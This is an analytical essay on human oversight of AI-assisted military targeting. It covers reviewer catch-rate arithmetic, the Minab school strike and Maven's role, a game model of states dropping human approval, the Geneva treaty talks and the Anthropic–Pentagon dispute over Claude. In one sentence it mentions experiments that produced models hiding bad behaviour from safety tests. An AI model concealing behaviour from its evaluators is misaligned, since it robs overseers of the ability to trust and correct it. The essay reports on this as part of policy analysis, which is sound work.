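The Lavender figures are disputed, but they are useful for working out what a quick check can do. One reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 targets finishes in 5 hours and 33 minutes. If 10% of the targets are wrong, the list contains 100 mistakes. Suppose the reviewer catches one mistake in ten and never rejects a correct target. Then 90 wrong attacks go ahead:

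**wrong attacks = targets × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)**

The reviewer approves 990 targets, of which 9.1% are wrong, hardly better than the original 10%. Preventing ten wrong attacks is still well worth five and a half hours of work. The danger is that other people will rely on the check. If commanders accept software with a 12% error rate because an officer reviews every target, 108 wrong attacks go ahead, more than the 100 they would have had from the 10% software with no review.

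Suppose instead that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each target and catches 70 of the 100 mistakes. One person would need 167 hours, but 20 people reviewing different targets at the same time would need 8 hours and 20 minutes.

AI should make it easier to find those reviewers. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps that used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If an army moved 200 of the people this freed into review, they could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets and finish in 50 minutes. Finding 200 skilled analysts would be difficult, and the catch rates here are invented. But for strikes planned in advance, the time available for review depends largely on how many people an army assigns to it.

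Ukraine has fewer people to spare. Its Avengers software analyses drone and camera footage and can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 2,000 hours, or 50 people working 40-hour weeks. However, Ukraine does not have the munitions to attack everything the software flags, so it only needs to carefully review the targets it intends to hit.

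### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, reportedly killing more than 120 children. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the US military has not formally accepted responsibility. However, it adds that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

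Outdated data explains much of what went wrong. The school had once shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images described in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* show a single compound in 2013, then a fence and a separate entrance for the school in 2016. American databases still listed the site as a military facility. The analyst's note had recorded changes there in 2019, but investigators say it was missed.

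Central Command reportedly took its coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data. Völkerrechtsblog, citing the New York Times, says that when such data are out of date, officers are expected to check them against a second agency's imagery before a strike. According to Just Security, planners reportedly did not check current imagery.

According to The New Arab, CNN reported in July that officials, for the sake of expediency, bypassed software alerts to re-verify old intelligence. If so, they disregarded a correct warning, which is the opposite of automation bias.

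AI's part in the strike is much less clear. The Decoder reports that Maven, which has Anthropic's Claude built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Military Times reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 in 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest, and that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. Military Times also cites Pentagon data that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, but these figures come from a 2024 report and may not describe the version used in Iran.

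In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign held people responsible for the strike. In September, Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon's unreleased review named flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) repeats all four factors in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline mentions only AI. Pentagon officials reply that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide on every strike.

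None of these accounts says that software misidentified an image of the school as a base. AI could still have contributed by helping to move an outdated entry onto a strike list, or by making targeting so fast that nobody checked the entry. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI systems amplify existing failures and did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence in this case. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far.

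Some basic facts remain in dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one person familiar with the strike said the building was on the target list as a factory. Another said there was an arms depot in the area, but did not know whether the Americans had hit the school by accident or mistaken it for the depot. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). That would explain why American forces attacked the area, but not why they hit the school.

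Egypt Independent reports that investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, and that officials then said they needed to examine the failures further. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). There is no sign that the Pentagon has published the report since.

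More time alone would not have saved the school, because a reviewer who spent an hour on the database entry would still have read that the site was a military facility. Suppose a target list contains 100 mistakes, 60 from old data and 40 from software misreading good data. A careful reviewer who relies on the same data might catch 36 of the 40 but none of the 60, leaving 64 wrong targets. If the reviewer also had recent imagery and used it to catch 48 of the 60, 16 would remain.

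Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, but it still cannot correct the military's main databases. The changes are sensible, but if officials bypassed the earlier alerts, new ones will help only when someone has to resolve them before a strike.

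### What each side concludes

People who want more autonomy and people who want more oversight both use this kind of evidence. Wesley and Poynton call the operator's last click a ritual and conclude that people should make the important judgments before launch. They are right that a click can be worthless, but that alone does not justify removing it. In the Lavender example, removing the reviewer raises the number of wrong attacks from 90 to 100. Their proposal is an improvement only if the army spends the time it saves on earlier checks that catch more than ten mistakes.

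Minab is also an awkward case for them, because the site had changed about ten years before the launch and nobody had corrected its entry in the data. Having people make the judgment earlier does little good if nobody revisits it when the facts change.

Advocates of oversight want fewer targets, more time for each, and independent sources. Klare (2026) warns in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that less time for review raises the risk of error. But a law that merely required human approval would probably have changed nothing at Minab. An army can leave every final decision to humans and still give them almost no chance to find a mistake. In March Cooper promised that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot" and, in the same remarks, praised AI for doing in seconds work that had taken hours or days, DefenseScoop reported.

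People also make such mistakes without new AI models. Lawfare, which blames the Pentagon's practices, cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after forces misidentified their targets. A slower war would still have had errors, and a slower first day can be a military disadvantage if missiles that survive it are fired at cities or bases. That risk is a reason to hurry a strike on a mobile launcher, but a poor reason to hurry one on a building that has stood in the same place for over a decade.

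### When review changes the outcome

Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as the sustained ability to understand, challenge or override what a system produces. They propose compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds, outputs that people can understand, and records that auditors can inspect. Their work, the experiments and the two cases suggest several conditions that a useful review should meet, and these conditions affect speed very differently.

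| Condition | What it improves | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has information that the software did not use | Catches errors in the underlying data | Minutes if recent images exist, perhaps hours or days if someone must collect them |
| The reviewer makes a judgment before seeing the recommendation | Reduces the pull of the machine's answer | Perhaps a minute or more per target |
| Each reviewer has a limited number of targets | Leaves time to look properly | Little with enough staff, otherwise fewer attacks per day |
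| The reviewer can reject or postpone an attack without penalty | Lets doubts affect the decision | Some real targets escape |
| The screen shows the source, date and confidence of each claim | Draws attention to weak evidence | A few seconds |
| Auditors test the reviewers | Reveals how many errors they catch | A small share of staff time |

Independent information is the most valuable of these conditions for planned strikes, and a second-source rule proposed in the United States would require it. It is also the most likely to delay an attack, so it makes sense to concentrate it where mistakes are likely or especially harmful. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets have old data or civilians nearby, and these include 60 of the 100 mistakes. Ten-minute reviews of only those 200 would take 33 hours instead of 167 and, at the same 70% catch rate, would find 42 mistakes instead of 70.

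Kahn and colleagues note that explaining an AI system's output can increase misplaced trust if the explanation is too simple or demands too much thought, especially among people who know little about AI. A one-line note that the latest image of a building is seven years old is probably more useful to a reviewer than a long account of how the software reached its answer.

The Cipher Brief suggests limiting how many priority alerts one person receives and treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who approves 99% of them catches at most a tenth of the mistakes. The same approval rate would be fine if only 1% were wrong, so an army also needs to know the software's error rate.

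A more direct test would be to add known non-targets to the queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching a weapon, and count how many the reviewers approve. Airports similarly test screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans. If reviewers approve 45 of 50 planted non-targets, their commander knows that the check is close to a formality and can add staff, shorten the list or find another source before more real attacks go ahead.

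The Patriot crew in 2003 had almost no time for any of this, and neither would a ship's operator facing ten fast missiles at once. The Cipher Brief proposes keeping individual approval for slower, high-stakes decisions and allowing supervised automatic defence against mass attacks. That is more honest than counting a reflexive button press as a safeguard, but the automatic defence must then be reliable enough to work without individual approval.

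## Whether rivals leave a choice

An army could give its reviewers recent images and plenty of time and still lose to a rival that had stopped reviewing attacks. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at a summit in Spain that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". They want responsible limits on military AI but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by giving up restraint whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had kept it. Whether armed forces are in one depends largely on how much their own accidents would harm them.

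### A game between two states

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to keep human approval for a class of weapon. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. If both keep approval, each gets 4. If only one drops it, that state gets 5 minus *c*, where *c* is the expected harm from its weapons' accidents, and its rival gets 0. If both drop it, neither has an advantage and each faces a faster, more dangerous opponent, so each gets 3 minus *c*. A's result comes first in each cell.

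| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 − c |
| **A drops approval** | 5 − c, 0 | 3 − c, 3 − c |

A and B face the same choice. If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by keeping it and 5 − *c* by dropping it, so A does better by dropping it only when *c* is below 1. If B drops approval, A gets 0 by keeping it and 3 − *c* by dropping it, so A does better by dropping it when *c* is below 3.

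With *c* at 0.5, each state does better by dropping approval, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, because both drop it and get 2.5 when both could have had 4. With *c* at 2, each state does best by copying the other. It is stable for both to keep approval, because a state that dropped it alone would get 3 instead of 4. It is also stable for both to drop it, because a state that went back to approval alone would get 0 instead of 1. With *c* at 3.5, each state keeps approval even if the other drops it, because following would leave it with −0.5.

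When *c* is between 1 and 3, the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will keep approval with probability *p*, A should keep it too when

**p > (3 − c) ÷ 2**

When *c* is 2, A only has to think that B is more than 50% likely to keep approval. The threshold is 90% when *c* is 1.2 and 10% when *c* is 2.8.

Anyone who says rivals leave no choice is therefore assuming that *c* is below 1, or that it is somewhat higher and the rival is likely to drop approval. People who point to the Patriot's friendly fire, or to a flaw that every copy of a weapon shares, are arguing that *c* is larger. The two groups could agree on every other number in the table. Nobody has measured *c*, and it surely varies between weapons. It is probably low for a gun defending a ship in open water, much higher for a drone searching a supply road, and above 3 for nuclear launch.

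The payoff of 5 is also open to dispute, because it applies only if dropping approval brings an advantage. Where the time approval takes doesn't matter, as in a planned strike on a refinery, a state that drops approval alone gets 4 − c, so it has no reason to drop it.

The two states may also have different accident costs. If A's is 0.5 and B's is 2, A drops approval whatever B does, and B follows because a payoff of 1 is better than 0, so the less careful state determines what both do. A government that does not mind killing civilians counts fewer of its accidents as costs, so its *c* can be low even if its software is bad.

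In this game, two states that trust each other get 4 each when *c* is 2. If engineers cut *c* to 0.5 by improving the software, each state is tempted to drop approval, and both end up with 2.5. Safer autonomous weapons can therefore leave both states worse off, although a state whose rival has already dropped approval would want them.

Finally, the game assumes that a state's accidents harm it equally whether or not its rival has dropped approval. If two autonomous forces can provoke each other into escalation, accidents do more harm when both states have dropped approval. Suppose *c* is 0.5 for a state that drops approval alone but 3.5 when both do. Each state would then want to drop approval only if the other kept it, as in a game of chicken, and the first to commit to dropping it would win.

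### What China and Russia say and what they field

China has repeatedly told the Geneva talks that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control, the standard that the United States rejects. It supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", which according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only weapons that have all five of these traits: they are lethal, they are fully autonomous with no possibility of intervention, nobody can terminate them, their effects are indiscriminate, and they evolve in ways nobody controls. The ban would allow a drone that nobody could recall if its software stopped learning before launch. China would give up almost nothing under this ban, because few generals would want a weapon that met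 the whole definition.

By 2018 there was already a gap between what China said about autonomous weapons and what its military was doing. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) describes how Chinese diplomats called on 13 April that year for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that it should cover only use, which would leave China free to develop them. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

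In March 2026 a state-owned Chinese company demonstrated Atlas, a system with which one operator directed up to 96 fixed-wing drones. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026) reports the claim that the drones can tell targets apart, divide up tasks and strike by themselves. China is also testing the GJ-11, a stealth drone meant to fly with a high degree of autonomy alongside piloted aircraft. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Georgetown University researchers who examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes of AI that can identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

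This is good evidence that China wants the option of dropping human approval, but weak evidence that it has done so. A manufacturer's demonstration shows what the company wants buyers and rivals to believe. Some Chinese programmes reportedly still have a human make the final decision to attack. At ten seconds per target, one operator could approve 96 targets individually in 16 minutes.

China's motives may also have little to do with what America does. The Georgetown researchers suggest that military AI appeals to China's leaders partly because they distrust their own officers. The leaders have purged more than half of the most senior officers since Xi Jinping began a crackdown on corruption. If the researchers are right, China's decision would not change much whether America held back or raced ahead.

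Russia is more open about wanting no new rules. It accepts that people must answer for lethal force, but it holds that each state should decide the "forms and methods" of human control for itself. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) lists the methods Russia considers sufficient, including fail-safes, limits on targets, area and time, realistic testing, operator training, and a technical means of stopping the weapon. In Russia's view, a commander need not approve each attack. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can protect civilians better because they are precise and do not tire.

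The later V2U drones, which nobody could stop after launch, are hard to reconcile with this position. Russia could reply that its list gives possible methods and does not require every weapon to have all of them, but that means the list restricts little.

Pilots steer some other Russian drones through a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, so a person can watch and abort the attack until the last moment. The Lieber Institute reports that Russian forces have used these drones to deliberately hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians in the war in 2025 and injured 3,288, with casualties up 120% on the year before. Human control does not protect civilians from an operator who means to kill them. A treaty on control could still be useful, because a state that cannot blame the software has fewer excuses.

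The premise that rivals will adopt these weapons regardless of what others do is well supported for Russia, which has apparently used some weapons that pick their own targets, though there is little sign that this has given it much advantage. The premise is unproven for China, the rival cited in most American arguments for adopting them quickly. An official in Beijing could make the same argument about the United States, which is developing its own autonomous aircraft and keeps its weapons reviews mostly secret. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to complete the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against.

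### Why software limits are hard to verify

Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but they cannot see whether a drone needs approval for each attack. Kendall objected to a ban for this reason. Even an inspector who read the drone's whole program could not be sure what the army would load the next day. States also have good reason to keep the program secret, since an enemy could use it to fool the weapon. The Lieber Institute says checking compliance therefore depends mostly on each state's reviews of its own weapons, and China reveals very little about how it conducts them.

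When states face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, fast detection can make restraint worthwhile even if each would be tempted to cheat in a single round. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and two states face the same choice every year. A state that secretly drops approval gains half a point a year until its rival notices. Once the rival drops approval too, the first state gets 2.5 points a year instead of 4. If the rival takes a year to notice, the first state loses its gain within four months of the rival's response. If the rival takes ten years, losing the gain takes more than three years.

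One of several partial checks is to examine wreckage, as Ukrainian specialists did with the V2U. If 5% of a rival's drones had no link to an operator, specialists who examined a random sample of 60 wrecks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This check is inexpensive and needs nobody's permission, but it works only once the weapons are in use.

After each attack, an army could also lodge a digital fingerprint of its record with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the record, and it would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The army would not have to reveal the record unless a dispute arose, when it could hand it over and others could check that it was the original. But the fingerprint would not prove that a person had really considered the target, or that the army had recorded every attack.

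The declaration from the Spanish summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, REAIM (2026), recommends audit trails, testing, legal reviews and incident reports within each country. Between countries, it suggests that governments voluntarily share their policies and review methods, explore visits to each other's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. In its post on China's arms industry, the Lieber Institute sees limited room for Chinese and Western military lawyers to discuss how they review weapons, and for more transparency about drone exports. These measures would do more to help honest states reassure each other than to detect violations.

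Reassurance can still be enough. In the game, A needs certainty about B only when *c* is close to 1. When *c* is 2, any check that raised A's confidence from 40% to 60% would change A's best choice. States could also agree on limits that satellites and radar can verify, such as keeping armed uncrewed boats out of a disputed strait. Such a rule would not require human approval, but it would limit what the weapons can do without it.

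### Blinding lasers and landmines

States have given up useful weapons before, with mixed results. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, although American and Chinese manufacturers had already built portable lasers that could do this. The United States, China and Russia have all joined. The protocol does not provide for inspections, yet no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon since.

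The ban on blinding lasers deprived armies of very little. They could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. The forbidden act was also easy to define and hard to hide, since the blinded soldiers' injuries would be evidence of it. In the terms of the game, a state that broke the ban alone might get a payoff of 4.1, before subtracting the harm it would suffer from the outrage.

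States gave up more by joining the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Mines help a small army slow a large one along a long border, and Russia never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the treaty, citing the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. Those four countries and Finland had left by the end of February 2026, having concluded that they could not safely do without a weapon their likely attacker kept. But most of the treaty's roughly 165 members stayed, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

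Many autonomous weapons resemble mines more than blinding lasers. They are cheap, they may help a smaller army that is short of soldiers, and at least one likely attacker already has them. A broad ban would therefore be fragile along Russia's border. A narrower ban, for instance on weapons that choose individual people as targets, might last longer because armies would lose less by obeying it. But even that ban might not hold, because mines also wait for a person and attack without anyone's approval, and five governments have just decided that they need mines.

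### The American objection to fixed standards

US delegates have made the security-risk claim in Geneva, where a group of government experts has discussed these weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to a Lieber Institute post on the American position, the delegates repeatedly argue that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters most, that fixed standards of control could make forces less effective against adversaries who face no such constraints, and that people remain accountable whatever the weapon does.

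In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. That wording sets a standard for the person's honesty and effort. A commander who sincerely believed a road was clear of civilians, and had taken reasonable care to find out, would probably meet it even if nobody could see the road or recall the drones. A standard of control would depend on what the commander could know and do.

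The delegation also repeated the point that no single threshold could suit every weapon. This is a good reason to reject a rule that someone must approve every shot. But "context-appropriate" control varies with the setting by definition, so the point is a poor reason to reject it, and the real disagreement is over the word "control".

America's closest allies are evidently less worried. Australia, Britain and Germany supported the longer phrase in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia complained that the term was subjective and had no general relation to international law. In a 2026 session transcribed by the United Nations, one delegation argued for keeping "human control" because courts need it to establish who is responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. The American answer is that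 commanders stay responsible anyway, but that principle is hard to apply to a commander who could not have prevented the crime.

The argument about unconstrained adversaries is strong against a limit that the United States adopts alone. It is weaker against a CCW treaty, because the convention works by consensus, so Russia and China would have to accept the text. They might still refuse to ratify the treaty or cheat on it, and cheating is a serious worry because verification is poor. But the voluntary norms that the United States prefers are no easier to verify. These norms leave the country free to respond if a rival cheats, though so does a treaty with a withdrawal clause, as five countries showed by leaving the mine treaty.

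### The summit in Spain

The declaration from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña is a useful test of the American objection because it was non-binding and set no fixed standard. It states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should be appropriate to the context, the function, the technology and factors such as fatigue. Although this is very close to the Pentagon's own policy, both the United States and China declined to endorse the declaration.

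Waldersee reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 later that month, and a later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45. More than 50 countries had endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 the one from the second, in Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both. RSIS says that China also endorsed the 2023 text, but Reuters reports that the backers of the earlier documents did not include China.

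Attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said others were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even if they were not legally binding. The declaration was also weaker than the expert commission behind it had wanted. RSIS notes that it left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear launch decisions and a permanent forum for talks.

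Five days after the summit, the National Defense University published *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), which argues that "the tempo of AI-based action affords greater advantage" than the slower work of developing norms. Many American officials probably think this way. But Annett still wants human authority, shifting with the pace of the fight and the risk of escalation, and she recommends a human in the loop for decisions that commit a country to a course of action. The Spanish declaration would have allowed all of this.

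Ukraine signed the document. It is fighting for its survival and has more experience with AI drones than almost any other country, yet it evidently did not think the principles would make it lose the war. Because the document is non-binding, Ukraine's signature is weak evidence of whether it would accept a strict treaty, but it does make the American refusal harder to explain by military need.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

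UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In September the expert group adopted a report by consensus, and its chair presented the agreed elements of a possible instrument to diplomats preparing the CCW's review conference in November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already urged governments to ensure that any changes to this text strengthened it. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed talks on a binding treaty and wanted to finish them within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

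Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed after that. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark words that states have not agreed, and someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room seemed able to explain. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then just an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

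At about two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States in his headline. His account of the last night is mostly about Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States played a less visible part. The legal news service Jurist reports that it favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, and Løvold describes both countries cutting down the text during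 the week, as they had in September.

The word "elaborate" commits states to drafting a text, whereas "negotiate" would have committed them to bargaining over one they intended to adopt. The expert group has until the end of 2028, and states will decide only then whether the result should be binding. Any one of the 128 parties can still block it then.

The new mandate is still a little stronger than the old ones. In 2021, states told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023, they asked it to consider and formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its" nature (United Nations, 2025). The 2026 mandate returns to the 2021 verb, "elaborate", but applies it to an instrument instead of possible measures. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of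 the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The outcome shows little about whether rivals would obey a treaty, because the talks never got that far, but it does show that two of the main military powers did not want to test this. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, attributes the great powers' reluctance to their pursuit of innovation, military advantage and status, and notes that consensus lets any one of them block a decision. Each power can then argue against restrictions on itself because the others remain unrestricted.

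Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. A majority could write a stronger treaty there, as supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out. The complaint that adversaries face no constraints would then be true for the treaty's members, which would probably be harder for Estonia to accept than for Austria or Ireland.

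### The security case for a treaty

Treaty supporters usually argue from law and ethics, but they also have security arguments, and one of the best comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In the game, both states do better if they both keep approval than if they both drop it, even if their weapons never have an accident. If *c* is low and each state would otherwise drop approval, an enforceable agreement gives both a gain that neither can get alone. "Our rivals will do it anyway" is therefore a reason to try to bind them, and it defeats the case for a treaty only if nobody can make the treaty work.

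Another argument for regulating AI weapons now is that governments can agree to ban a weapon more easily before their forces depend on it, as they did with blinding lasers. Activists say that forces have so far used drones that strike independently in only a few instances. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want rules before such weapons become too common to regulate easily. Opponents can fairly answer that nobody yet knows which of these weapons will prove valuable or dangerous, so rules written now may forbid the wrong ones.

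Supporters also fear that the weapons will spread to armed groups. Hiebert lists extremists acquiring them among the main dangers, and even the mild Spanish declaration mentions terrorists tampering with military data. Guidance modules are already cheap, and some recognition software is free. An armed group could gain more from autonomy than an army does, because it would no longer need trained pilots or a radio link that soldiers could trace. If it wanted to kill civilians, its *c* would also be close to zero, and it would have no capital or fleet that others could threaten in return. A great power that helps make such weapons cheap and reliable may lose more security to these groups than it gains over its rivals.

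A treaty could affect the supply of finished weapons, though it would not bind armed groups or eliminate free software. Finished weapons are more dangerous than home-made ones because they have been tested. China has sold armed drones to dozens of states, and the drones have appeared in more than a dozen conflict zones. The Lieber Institute says that these drones are not fully autonomous, but it sees little reason to expect restraint when China has more autonomous ones to sell. A treaty with export rules would matter most for sales like these, if China joined.

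States would still need to defend themselves against the home-made versions, most obviously with automatic guns or interceptors. A treaty that banned these defences would leave its members more exposed to armed groups, so its drafters would have to distinguish weapons that attack incoming drones from weapons that seek out vehicles or people. The Pentagon's directive already makes a similar distinction by not requiring senior review for supervised defensive weapons that target equipment.

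## Who sets the limits in the United States

The Geneva talks may not produce an agreed text before the end of 2028, if they produce one at all. Until then, Americans have to decide what limits to put on their own weapons. In 2026, an AI company tried to set a limit in a contract, the Pentagon rejected it, an appeals court sided with the Pentagon, and members of Congress drafted their own limits.

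### The quarrel over Claude

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was already a military supplier when the dispute began. American forces used Claude in the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth's January strategy called for AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which conflicted with those prohibitions. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

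Amodei explained the refusal in a public statement. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run them, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier setting conditions.

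President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". This finding lets the department keep a product out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

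American forces used Claude on 28 February, the first day of the campaign against Iran and the day after Hegseth's deadline. An army can, without contradiction, rely on a tool today and worry about depending on it next year. But this use suggests that officials were less worried about faults in Claude than about its maker's terms.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Its published terms allow all lawful uses but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That condition excludes little, because Directive 3000.09 rarely requires a human to approve an attack. OpenAI said the contract fixed the rules as they stood, so that a later policy change could not loosen it. The company's agreement to supply its models only through the cloud is probably a more effective limit, because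 a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach the cloud.

### Reliability, security and authority

The dispute mixed up three independent questions: whether AI weapons are reliable enough, whether refusing them weakens security, and whether a supplier may decide how they are used. Someone could think Claude is far too unreliable to run a weapon and still believe that a company should not write that judgment into a government contract.

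Amodei's claim that frontier models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons is easy to accept. Claude is a general-purpose model, no published test measures how well it picks military targets, and Anthropic's own experiments have produced models that hide bad behaviour from safety tests. But the claim covers only frontier models. The V2U finds its targets with a small recognition program and the Phalanx uses fixed rules, so a person can agree with Amodei and still favour autonomous weapons built on other software.

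How much Anthropic's refusal harms security depends on what the Pentagon would otherwise have done with Claude. The best arguments for removing human approval involve jammed drones and fast missiles. Claude runs in data centres, so a jammed drone could not reach it, and a language model would be of little use to a ship's gun with six seconds to stop a missile. Claude could more plausibly work in a headquarters, assigning targets to a hundred drones at once, and a ban might do some harm there. But the Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the Pentagon runs any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so in February the ban was probably doing very little harm. Removing Claude from everything else likely did more. The Pentagon could fairly answer that it buys software for years ahead, and that a limit that is harmless now may not stay so.

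The effect of Anthropic's refusal also depends on other suppliers. If another company's model is just as good, the refusal barely inconveniences the military and keeps no weapons off the battlefield. The refusal matters more, for better or worse, if Claude is well ahead of its competitors. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would make any one supplier matter less. It has sections on competition in AI procurement and on adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform.

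The hardest of these issues is who has the authority to set limits. Voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive, and a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier to approve the next step. A supplier that can change its model remotely could also disrupt an operation accidentally. The opposing argument is that a supplier can set limits without taking command, just as a crane manufacturer can specify a maximum load without taking over the building site. The manufacturer knows what the crane can bear, and the builders are free to buy a stronger one.

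Amodei's reliability argument resembles a manufacturer's maximum load rating. It implies that the limit should end once the models pass suitable tests, though under the contract Anthropic would have both supplied the models and judged whether they passed. The ban on mass surveillance was closer to a moral condition, and there the government has a better case that Congress and the courts should decide. The Pentagon could have responded to either condition by buying from another supplier. Declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk was harsher because it also affected the contractors who had built Claude into their work for the department.

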